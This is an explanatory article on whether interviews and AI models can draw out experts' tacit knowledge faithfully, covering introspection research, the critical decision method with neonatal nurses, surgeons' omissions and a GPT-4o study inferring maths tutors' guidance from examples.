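# Can AI models draw out experts' tacit knowledge and report it faithfully?

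## What experts cannot say, and what a faithful report would be

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. Doctors rely on it to recognise a disease at the bedside, and taxonomists rely on it to identify an insect's species. Elicitation means drawing knowledge out of a person by asking questions, setting tasks or watching the person work. Human interviewers have done this for decades, and large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to write in ordinary language, now do some of it too. LLMs interview experts, infer rules from experts' decisions and write accounts of what the experts believe.

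Such an account can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest and careful. The expert may have no words for what they know, or may sincerely give reasons that played no part in the decision. Whoever writes the account may then alter what the expert said.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell", a phrase people still quote. Polanyi's earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives examples. Cyclists know how to stay upright but may have no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they do it. Most people can recognise a familiar face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even then they used the picture only as one clue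 among others.

Polanyi explained this by the way attention works. A person attends to a whole, such as a face, and relies on the details that make it up without attending to them. He called attending to something "focal" knowing and relying on it "subsidiary" knowing, and he held that nobody can know the same detail in both ways at once. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball, for example, misses the stroke. This is awkward for an interviewer, who typically asks about the details, because the expert's skill depends on not attending to them.

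Polanyi accepted that analysing a skill can be useful. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts involved, which may help trainers, but a list of these acts leaves out the knack of coordinating them. Pupils still have to discover by their own effort how to carry out a teacher's instructions, and the teacher could not have told them what they discover. Similarly, a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but be unable to use that knowledge until they have practised on patients.

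Polanyi's phrase covers several obstacles, which the sociologist Harry Collins separated in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by taking part in that community's life.

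Words can capture most relational tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins described it as tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the listener needs to know. The right question brings it out, at least a bit at a time. Collins thinks somatic knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, can also be explained in principle. The cyclist cannot supply the explanation, which would have to come from scientists who study the body, and reading it would not enable anyone to ride. He sees no way to describe collective knowledge fully from what anyone knows now, though he leaves open that somebody may find one. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on what other people accept.

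A case from physics shows that experts can state a reason for a collective judgement without being able to convey when it applies. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them praised it as professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. The reasons they could give were that they had never heard of the journal or the author, and that the journal's authors mostly cited one another. Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that one could try to turn the last reason into a formal index of self-citation, but it is hard to know where to set the limit.

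Collins and Thorne argue that physicists build up this sense mostly by talking within closed groups, whereas language models build on what people have written down. An interview can give a model some of that talk, but it provides only one member's account of the community's judgement and doesn't make the model a member.

The three kinds usually occur together, and Collins notes that they feel alike to the person who lacks them, so an expert's silence does not show which kind is missing. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that medical experts who explain a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70% of the critical decisions, and attributes this to knowledge that is largely unconscious. Cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that press experts to go through everything they use in a task, can recover some of what they omit. When surgeons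 taught with its help, they described on average 22% more steps than they did unprompted. The two figures come from different studies, so they do not show how much experts still leave out after good questioning.

### Being wrong about one's own reasons

A fluent but false explanation is harder to detect than an expert's silence. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), contains the best-known evidence that people produce such explanations. In one experiment, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, none of the 52 shoppers mentioned position, and virtually all of them denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

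Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they often report what they judge to be a plausible cause, without consulting any memory of how they chose. Their explanation is then right only when the real cause is an obvious one.

Their review also describes an older problem-solving experiment, which is closer to expert work. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds and made it a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had shown some of them a useless cue beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of those people credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

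There are reasons to be cautious about the stocking experiment. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that in several of their studies people may have been right to name some other factor as more important. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the experiment concerns what caused a decision, while introspection is about the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper could know how she compared the stockings without knowing what had influenced the comparison. The distinction seems right, but it only partly helps anyone collecting expertise, who usually wants to know about both the causes and the process.

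*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposes that people can reliably report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. People who think aloud while working voice that content, but those who answer later must retrieve it from long-term memory, which is fallible, and they tend to infer an answer when they have nothing to retrieve. The interviewer's wording also matters, because "What were you thinking just then?" prompts people to remember, while "Why do you suppose you did that?" prompts them to theorize.

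Ericsson and Simon found that in most of the studies in the 1977 review, researchers had asked the wrong kind of question or had asked it too late. Some had asked people how they would have reacted under other conditions, which people could not answer from memory. When researchers collected statements during a task, the statements closely matched behaviour. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that talking during a decision generally gave more material, and more insight into the steps, than reporting afterwards.

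The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon observed that these are the things their own theory predicts people will report.

The theory implies that thinking aloud is likely to reveal least where expertise is deepest, because people report a process less often and less fully once repetition has made it automatic, and experts have repeated theirs more than anyone. Most interviews also take place after the event and ask how the expert usually works, the format Ericsson and Simon trusted least. The critical decision method avoids part of this problem by taking the expert back through a single remembered incident.

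Newer evidence suggests that people know their own decision processes better than earlier work implied. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main task, people made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices and compared the two sets. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Decision scientists who had read a description of the homes task predicted 0.44. Other participants, who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy, described that person's weights less accurately than the person did, so the choosers were probably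 not just guessing from their own behaviour. People were worse at identifying how they had combined the attributes, with between 35% and 47% getting it fully right.

These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues listed the nine attributes for their participants and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, whereas nobody had listed position for the shoppers. People seem able to say how much a factor affected their choice when they knew it was involved, but that does not cover cues an expert has not noticed. The participants were also members of the public choosing homes and films, and professional judgement built up over twenty years may work differently.

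### Words, beliefs and decisions

If experts can be mistaken about their own reasons, we need to specify what a report should be faithful to. A report can match what the expert said, believes or does, and these can differ.

Suppose a pear grower decides each autumn when to start picking. An interviewer asks what she looks for when she tests the fruit, and she answers, "Firmness, mostly." She believes seed colour matters just as much, but the question made her think of the pressure gauge in her pocket. Her records for twelve seasons show that she started picking whenever three hot days were forecast, whatever the gauge read. A report that she goes mostly by firmness would match her words but neither her beliefs nor her decisions. A report that she weighs firmness and seed colour equally would match her beliefs, but nothing in the transcript supports it. A report that she picks ahead of hot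 weather would let a reader predict when she will start next autumn, but she might well reject it.

Each kind of fidelity needs its own evidence. A researcher can check a report of what the grower said against a recording. To test whether a description matches her decisions, the researcher can see whether it predicts what she did in held-out cases, which are seasons not used in writing the description. Accurate predictions would still not prove that she decides by the rule described, because a different rule can lead to the same choices. Her beliefs are the hardest to test because no separate record of them exists. The researcher can only ask more questions or use member checking, which means showing her a summary and asking whether it is right.

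Usefulness is also separate from faithfulness. A standard harvesting guide might help a new farmhand more than any of the three reports, even if it matched nothing that this grower says, believes or does.

### Five steps between the expert and the report

Knowledge can get lost or change at five steps: the question, the answer, the paraphrase, the combination of several people's views, and the check with the expert.

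A leading question suggests an answer, assumes an unestablished fact or otherwise steers the respondent. Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. The students almost never mentioned the pairs when asked openly for their reasons, but when asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that these had probably had an effect. For some words, far more students said the pairs had influenced them than could actually have been influenced, so their agreement was a poor guide to the truth.

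Experts who feel obliged to answer a question can give a wrong answer. Ericsson and Simon recount the case of a boy who had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. When asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he did not know. The experimenters pressed him, and he gave a description that contradicted the actual signals, so his first answer was better data than his second.

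When a writer paraphrases an expert, the new wording can claim more than the expert did. For example, a grower's "Firmness, mostly" can become the tidier "the grower applies a firmness threshold".

Combining several views adds a further risk, since the average of two growers' rules may be a rule that neither follows. The person combining the views can also add their own. Collins's list of reasons for ignoring the fringe paper has eight items, seven of which came from the physicists. The other, that their training had directed their attention elsewhere, came from Collins's own understanding of how science works. Collins and Thorne say so, but a reader who saw only the list would credit all eight to the physicists.

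Having the expert check the summary can fix these problems only if the expert remembers what they thought before reading it. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, high school students discussed busing to integrate schools, in a group where the researchers had planted a persuasive fellow student. Many changed their minds. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they would compare the answers with the earlier questionnaire. The students still recalled views close to their new ones, and none reported that the discussion had changed their position. A well-written summary could have a similar effect on an expert, who would then approve it in good faith. In experiments on choice blindness, people even defend choices they never made.

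Researchers can use language models to interview many experts cheaply, including some whom no human interviewer would have time to see. But because the models can already produce plausible claims about most fields, they can fill gaps in an expert's account with those claims without anyone noticing.

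## Neonatal nurses: how human interviewers drew out unspoken cues

Nurses in neonatal intensive care look after newborn babies, most of them premature and some weighing a pound or less. One of the most common dangers is sepsis, an infection that spreads through the baby's circulation. A blood culture can confirm it, but the result takes 24 hours and may come too late. Experienced nurses often notice that something is wrong before the result arrives. In a 1993 paper, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported how nurses do this, based on interviews using a technique called the critical decision method.

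Researchers from the psychologist Gary Klein's company interviewed 17 registered nurses, who had worked in neonatal intensive care for about eight years on average. When asked directly how they could tell that a baby was becoming ill, nurses like these tended to say that it was intuition or experience. Klein writes in *The Power of Intuition* (2004) that they had trouble describing specifically what they noticed. One nurse told the interviewers that a nurse can hardly learn the signs of sepsis "until you see them" in a real baby.

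Klein tells the story of this nurse, whom he calls Darlene. Near the end of a quiet night shift, she walked past a baby girl in the care of Linda, an experienced nurse who was new to neonatal work. Darlene thought the baby "just looked funny", and only then looked more closely. The heel was still bleeding where a technician had pricked it for a blood sample. The skin seemed slightly mottled and the belly a little rounded, and the chart showed that the baby's temperature had fallen throughout the shift. Darlene asked Linda whether the baby had seemed lethargic, and Linda said yes. Darlene woke the duty doctor, who ordered antibiotics immediately. A day later the blood culture confirmed sepsis.

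Linda had seen nearly all the same signs, but had a harmless explanation for each. The baby's temperature was low but within the normal range, so she turned up the heat, four times in a row. The baby was sleepy, but babies sleep a lot. The bleeding could have come from a clumsy heel prick. Linda had been taught to look for signs of sepsis, as all the unit's new nurses were, but she could not yet see that these signs belonged together.

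Crandall and Getchell-Reiter got far more detail by taking nurses through incidents like this one than general questions had produced. The nurses had used 70 cues to recognise infection, 25 of which did not appear in the medical or nursing literature of the time. The research led to a handbook on sepsis for neonatal nurses.

The 25 new cues are good evidence that the interviews yielded more than textbook knowledge. People asked for their reasons may offer whatever sounds plausible, as the stocking experiment showed, and for a nurse the most plausible reasons would be those she learned in training. She could not have learned the new cues from a textbook, although she might have picked them up from colleagues.

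The cues may not all be reliable signs of infection, because interviews about babies who turned out to have sepsis do not show how often the same cues occur in babies who are well. The summary of a related grant on Grantome, a research funding database, describes a plan for experienced and novice nurses to evaluate a profile of nurses' decision making based on such interviews. Their approval would show that they recognised the description, but checking whether the cues predict infection would require patient records.

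### How the interview works

Gary Klein and two colleagues developed the critical decision method in a project with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to *Critical Decision Method*, an account on Klein's website. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described the procedure in a 1989 paper. By then, researchers had also used it with tank platoon leaders, paramedics, structural engineers and computer programmers. The interviewer goes over a single incident several times, asking for something different each time.

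The interviewer and the expert first choose a real, unusual incident in which the expert's own judgement mattered. Routine cases are less useful because experts handle them with little conscious thought and tend not to remember them distinctly.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) gives the opening requests from one set of interviews about necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. The interviewers first asked each nurse to describe a time when she had suspected the disease and her "guess turned out to be correct". Later they asked for a time when her hunch had been wrong, and one when she had missed the early signs or attributed them to another problem. The last two requests are valuable because people choosing their own stories may prefer the ones in which they were right.

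The expert then tells the story and builds a timeline with the interviewer. This puts events in order and exposes gaps, such as an hour when nothing seems to have happened but the nurse was worried afterward. In Militello's study, the interviewers also marked every point at which the nurse's assessment of the baby had changed. They marked an average of 3.8 points per incident, and as many as 11 in one.

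The interviewer next returns to each of these points with deepening questions. Someone interviewing Darlene might ask:

- "What could you see from where you were standing when you stopped?"
- "What did you think was wrong with her at that moment?"
- "Did she remind you of any other baby you had looked after?"
- "What did you want to find out from the chart?"

All of these questions are about one baby on one night. The interviewer doesn't ask Darlene how she recognises sepsis in general, which might lead her to recite a list from her training or make up a theory about herself. The interviewer works out the general pattern later by comparing many incidents. This spares the expert a task that people do badly, but it means any rule in the final report is the researcher's inference.

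In the final pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, which change one detail of the incident, such as "Suppose her temperature had been steady. Would you still have called the doctor?" or "What might a nurse in her first month have made of this?" These questions help show which cues mattered and which just happened to be present. The answers also deserve the least trust, because Darlene has no memory of a night on which the temperature was steady. Ericsson and Simon objected to hypothetical questions for the same reason. An answer to a "what if" question is best treated as a prediction and compared with what the expert does when such a case occurs.

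An interviewer can also suggest words to the expert while discussing a real event. Klein's account includes an example, from the ward rather than an interview. Linda had thought of the baby as "sleepy", but when Darlene asked whether the baby had been lethargic, which is a clinical sign, Linda agreed. That was the right question in an emergency, but in a research interview it would have been leading, and the transcript would have shown Linda reporting an observation she had not made in those terms. Asking "How did she seem to you at the feed?" would have let Linda choose her own word.

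### From incidents to a general description

Militello and her colleagues built a general account from nurses' separate stories. They interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals, for an hour and a half to two hours each. Managers had nominated 14 of them as experts, all with at least five years' experience in neonatal intensive care. The other five had between one and three years. The researchers used the changes of assessment marked on the timelines to divide the incidents into 117 stages, and recorded the cues, the nurse's level of concern and her actions at each stage.

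The nursing textbooks of the time already listed the common signs of the disease, but they usually didn't separate early signs from late ones, and they concentrated on the abdomen. The interviews mainly added structure. Militello sorted the cues into early gut signs, such as a swelling belly; signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity; and late gut signs, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen.

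She also described how nurses respond to these signs. An experienced nurse who sees one or two early gut signs starts to suspect the disease and looks for more. If two or more appear together with signs of infection, the nurse usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge. If a single late sign appears, the nurse calls a doctor immediately.

This description is much more useful than a bare list, because nearly every early sign appears at some point in most babies' stay and has a harmless explanation when it occurs alone. However, it combines about 30 incidents, and possibly no single nurse works exactly this way. To check the analysis, a second person coded a sample of 24 stages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two coders' agreement was about 0.81 for both the cues and the level of concern, but only 0.50 for the nurses' actions. The findings about when a nurse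 calls a doctor are therefore somewhat less reliable than those about what she notices.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the expert nurses and the less experienced ones. She suggested that two years of nursing might be long enough to learn effective strategies, since all the less experienced nurses had at least that much. Alternatively, the experts may have been better in some way that the interviews did not bring out. The study did not measure how accurately each nurse identified the disease, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

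Even an accurate description may not enable a novice to recognise a sick baby, as Linda's case suggests. Some later researchers have therefore used such interviews to design practice exercises. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, interviewed four interns, four senior residents and six expert physicians about recognising sepsis, to build simulations that reproduced the clinical cues. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) takes the same approach to training nursing students. In a simulation, trainees can encounter the cues all at once, as they would on a ward, which partly addresses Polanyi's point that pupils must discover part of a skill for themselves.

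### Thinking aloud instead

Researchers could instead have experts think aloud while they work. The experts would not have to rely on memory, and they would not yet know how the case will end. A nurse interviewed after a baby has recovered from sepsis knows the outcome, and may remember being surer than she was or noticing more than she did.

Thinking aloud also has drawbacks in a job like nursing. The researcher has to be present when something interesting happens, and can't know in advance when a baby will develop sepsis. An emergency is also a bad time to ask a nurse to keep talking. More fundamentally, thinking aloud captures only what has a person's attention, so as Darlene passed, she might have said only that the baby looked funny. An interviewer can later ask her what looked funny about the baby, but her answer will rely on memory.

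The two approaches can be combined. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the critical decision method as including both memory tasks and protocol analysis, the study of what people say as they think through a problem. Interviewers can also film experts at work and question them about the recording, as researchers did with the surgeons described below.

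### The bottleneck in building expert systems

Much of the demand for better interviews came from AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers were building expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by people. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, used several hundred if-then rules to suggest which bacteria might be causing a patient's infection and which antibiotics to give. "Knowledge engineers" obtained rules like these by questioning specialists at length and turning their answers into code.

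The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a leading figure in this work, called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck. A computer could apply a rule in an instant, but getting the rules out of an expert might take months, and the program would lack anything the expert forgot to mention. The engineers also had a strong incentive to ask for general rules, because their programs needed them. Experts are poor at supplying such rules, for the reasons Nisbett and Wilson had given.

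Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, credit expert systems with spurring new psychological research on expertise. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor listed building and evaluating such systems among the uses of their method. A later paper on neonatal care, *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems*, describes FLORENCE, an expert system intended to help staff choose ventilator settings for babies with breathing difficulties. The researchers used critical decision interviews to learn how staff made these choices. They also watched staff use the ventilator, partly because staff may reject a system that does not fit the way they work.

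Some researchers build statistical models from experts' past decisions, and others have combined interviews with decisions, as in recent work with maths tutors. But interviews remained the usual way to learn experts' reasons, so it mattered how much experts left out.

### How much surgeons leave out

Some of the best measurements come from studies of surgeons, because researchers can count the steps in an operation. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons as they performed a colonoscopy in front of a junior doctor. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think out loud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as possible. Afterwards they asked each surgeon to describe the procedure again from memory and add anything missing. An investigator then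 reviewed the films and questioned the surgeons in a series of structured interviews.

These interviews produced a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decisions, such as how hard one can push the instrument without causing harm. When the researchers compared the films with the lists, they found that the surgeons had mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps, explained how to carry out only 26% to 50% of the steps, and described 25% to 43% of the decisions.

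The size of these gaps depends on what is in the lists. No accepted standard existed for a colonoscopy, so Sullivan and colleagues built the lists from their interviews with the same three surgeons. One analyst did all the work, and nobody checked whether another would have produced the same lists. Some steps are fairly obvious, such as obtaining the patient's consent and lubricating the instrument. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to skills that have become automatic, so surgeons can no longer consciously inspect them. That is plausible for a decision about how hard to push, but a surgeon who does not mention consent probably didn't think it worth saying. In Collins's terms, the consent step would be relational knowledge, which a simple question can bring out.

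*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) improves on this design by bringing in other experts. It filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. It also interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 items. While teaching, the first three experts left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge items, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

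In the same study, the experts described 44% of the items at the start of their own interviews, before any prompting. Prompting raised this to 66%, but a third of the list was still missing, even though the interviewers were careful and knew what they were looking for. The figures come from only three experts, so the exact percentages could easily have been different.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, studied how ten trauma surgeons described inserting a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged artery in the thigh. Four described it from memory and left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Another five gave a more complete account of the steps with the help of surgical instruments and visual aids. The researchers used cognitive task analysis to question the remaining surgeon,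 chosen at random, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting protocol. They report that this method was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. Because only one surgeon had the full interview, the study cannot separate the effect of the questions from that surgeon's own ability to explain.

In all three studies, the experts seem to omit decisions at least as readily as actions, which is unfortunate because learners can see actions but not decisions. The true gaps may be larger than measured. Each standard came from what surgeons could say under questioning, so anything no surgeon could put into words is missing from both the standard and the teaching.

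Closing even part of the gap takes a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that their colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours, and they cite a rule of thumb that capturing one hour of focused expertise takes 30 to 35 hours. They also cite two randomised studies in which surgical trainees learned better from a curriculum based on such interviews. This is evidence that the interviews are useful, but not that they capture experts' knowledge faithfully.

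### Whether giving reasons changes the judgement

Asking people for reasons may affect their judgement as well as their explanation. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students to rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university major. The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had given reasons.

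A second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, found a similar effect. Students who analysed their reasons, or who evaluated every attribute of every course, made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to criteria that are not the best, perhaps because they are easier to put into words. A student might find it easy to write about how chunky a jam is and then give chunkiness too much weight. Evaluating many attributes seems to do harm differently, by making the options look more alike.

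The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives several reasons for caution about the jam study. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their opinions, so they may have forgotten or mixed up the flavours. In an early version, students who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but there were only five such students. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to appear consistent with what they had just written.

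The effect may depend on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that reasoning explicitly made people less accurate on an intuitive task but more accurate on an analytic one. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, looked for both effects and found neither. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The researchers chose a formula that people learn better by remembering earlier bugs than by weighing up the features, so justification should have made people less accurate. One group had to justify 20 of their 250 practice judgements well enough for someone else to reproduce them. They became as accurate as the others and were no more likely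 to switch to weighing up the features. In a second experiment, with 110 people and a task suited to weighing up features, justification did not improve accuracy and only made people less confident in the judgements they had to justify.

None of these participants was an experienced professional. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) write that thinking about reasons is particularly likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about the subject, and that a changed attitude is not necessarily worse. Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) reports that researchers have not found the same distortion in experts. This suggests that an interviewer's questions are less likely to distort the judgment of a nurse with ten years on the ward than that of a student tasting jam, although judging a sick baby by its look is closer to the intuitive task on which giving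 reasons hurt performance in McMackin and Slovic's study.

The critical decision method asks about decisions that are already over, so Darlene's answers could not change what she had done for the baby, although they might affect how she remembered it. Asking experts to justify a judgement they are still making is riskier, because the reasons they give may influence what they decide.

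## Maths tutors: a model that infers expertise from decisions

Interviews depend on what experts can put into words. Researchers can try to avoid that limit by giving a language model examples of experts' work and having it write down the rules the experts seem to follow. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with teachers' replies to children's mistakes in maths. OpenAI's GPT-4o read 320 examples and wrote guidance. Novices who used it wrote higher-scoring replies than novices who used guidance based on interviews with teachers. This is good evidence that the method can produce useful advice, but much weaker evidence for the title's claim that the model explained the experts.

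### Interviews with four teachers

The examples and the interview-based guidance both came from an earlier project, *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers obtained transcripts from a company that tutors American primary school pupils by text chat. Its tutors often responded to a pupil's mistake with a stock phrase such as "Good try", and the researchers wanted to know what experienced teachers would do instead.

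Four maths teachers took part, each with at least six years' experience. Two of them rewrote the tutors' replies to real mistakes, about 20 at a time, to make the replies more useful and caring. They then discussed with a researcher what they had noticed, how they had wanted to react, and why. Like the critical decision method, this kept the discussion on particular cases.

After four meetings, the researchers turned the patterns they had found into a three-step model. The teacher first infers the type of error, such as a guess, a misreading of the question or a careless slip. She then picks a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the problem. Finally, she identifies her intention, which might be to motivate the pupil or to diagnose the mistake. Each step has seven to eleven options. The two teachers approved the final version, and two others used it without difficulty. The first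 two teachers' approval shows that the steps suited them, but they may not have thought in those steps before anyone wrote them down.

Teachers then wrote replies to 700 mistakes and recorded their decision at each step. In an example that Cho and colleagues reproduce, a pupil had to work out how many cookies Mike has left if he starts with four and eats three, and answered ten. The tutor had called this a good try and awarded a point. The teacher also praised the try, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

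Wang and colleagues also tested whether the three steps helped GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, reply to mistakes. Other teachers compared each new reply with the tutor's original on a scale from −2 to 2, without knowing who had written which. The experts' replies averaged 1.02 and GPT-4's averaged 0.51. GPT-4 averaged 0.83 when given a teacher's decisions about the mistake, and 0.84 when it made its own choices from the same lists. With random choices, it averaged 0.26. Working through the steps helped when the choices were sensible, but the teachers' choices helped no more than GPT-4's own.

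### Three ways of asking for the experts' thinking

Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to "extract the thinking process of expert math teachers" and set it out as the decisions a teacher makes before replying to a mistake. They made the request in three ways:

- With no examples, so that GPT-4o had only its training to draw on.
- With 320 of the conversations, the most that would fit into its input. Each included the lesson topic, the messages leading up to the mistake, the novice tutor's reply and the expert's reply.
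- With the same 320 conversations and an instruction to use three steps, as the interview-based model does.

They ran each version ten times because GPT-4o's answers varied slightly. GPT-4o's training data ended about two weeks before Wang and colleagues published their work, so it could not have copied the interview-based model. But the data presumably included plenty of general advice on teaching.

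The guidance written without examples had nine steps. Several involved reflection, for instance on what the pupil already knows or how the reply might affect the pupil's confidence. The guidance from the conversations had eight steps, most of them actions: acknowledge the pupil's effort, explain the concept, ask probing questions, give an example and encourage another attempt. The three-step version was to identify the misunderstanding, clarify the concept and involve the pupil in correcting the mistake.

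None of this would surprise a teacher. GPT-4o was supposed to list only decisions that come before the first reply, but its eight steps include checking the pupil's understanding and ending the interaction with praise. The list reads more like a plan for a short lesson than a record of how someone thinks.

### What happened when the model and novices used the guidance

In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen before. It also served as the LLM judge (a language model that scores text), scoring every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human it sounded. The researchers averaged the three scores.

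In the second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths wrote the replies, in five groups of 85 to 99. Four groups each received one set of guidance, and the fifth received none. Everyone saw three examples of expert replies and then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers subtracted each score from the score of the expert's reply to the same mistake.

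| Source of the guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points gained over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 0.84 |
| Interviews with teachers | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, 320 conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o, 320 conversations, three steps required | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The guidance from the conversations did best in both studies, beating the interview-based guidance by 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by 0.52 when novices wrote them. Both differences were statistically significant. Novices who used the conversation-based guidance scored slightly above the experts on average, but the uncertainty is wide, from 0.61 points below the experts to 0.78 above. Cho and colleagues warn against concluding that the novices matched the experts.

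Requiring three steps lowered the scores of GPT-4o's replies by 0.09 points and widened the novices' gap by 0.55. The guidance was then no longer significantly better than the interview-based version in either study. Cho and colleagues conclude that a model must be free to choose the structure if it is to capture the details of expert behaviour. A simpler explanation is that condensing eight steps into three removed some concrete instructions, including the one about acknowledging effort.

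The researchers left out people who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. This removed 15 of the 100 people given the guidance written without examples, but only one of the 100 given no guidance. The remaining groups may therefore differ in attentiveness, although this is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### A gain mostly in caring

In the first study, the improvement was largest for caring. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.45 points higher for caring when it used the guidance from the conversations instead of the interview-based guidance. They scored 0.12 higher for sounding human and 0.17 higher for usefulness, though the gain in usefulness was not quite statistically significant. The novices' gap in caring shrank by 0.82 points, but the difference in usefulness was again not significant.

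Cho and colleagues suspect that the instruction to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort made much of the difference, because it is easy to follow. Novices who had this guidance opened about 60% of their replies with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% for novices whose guidance GPT-4o had written without examples.

GPT-4o may have learned this from the teachers, whose replies often begin with "Great try!" But the novice tutors did it too. Wang and colleagues found the mistakes by searching for phrases that tutors used after a wrong answer, including "good try", "great try" and "effort". In the cookie example, both the tutor and the teacher praised the pupil, but only the teacher offered a way to solve the problem. So the instruction can raise the caring score without conveying anything that teachers know and novices don't.

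Praise of this kind may not help pupils learn. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) lists "That's a good try!" as an example of a low-quality strategy, because it is not specific about what the pupil did. The paper reports a randomised trial with 783 tutors, about half of whom could use an AI assistant built on the interview-based decision model. Pupils passed a short end-of-lesson test in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the assistant and 62% of sessions with the others. Tutors with the assistant gave less generic encouragement and more often asked pupils to explain their reasoning. Their pupils did not rate them as significantly more caring.

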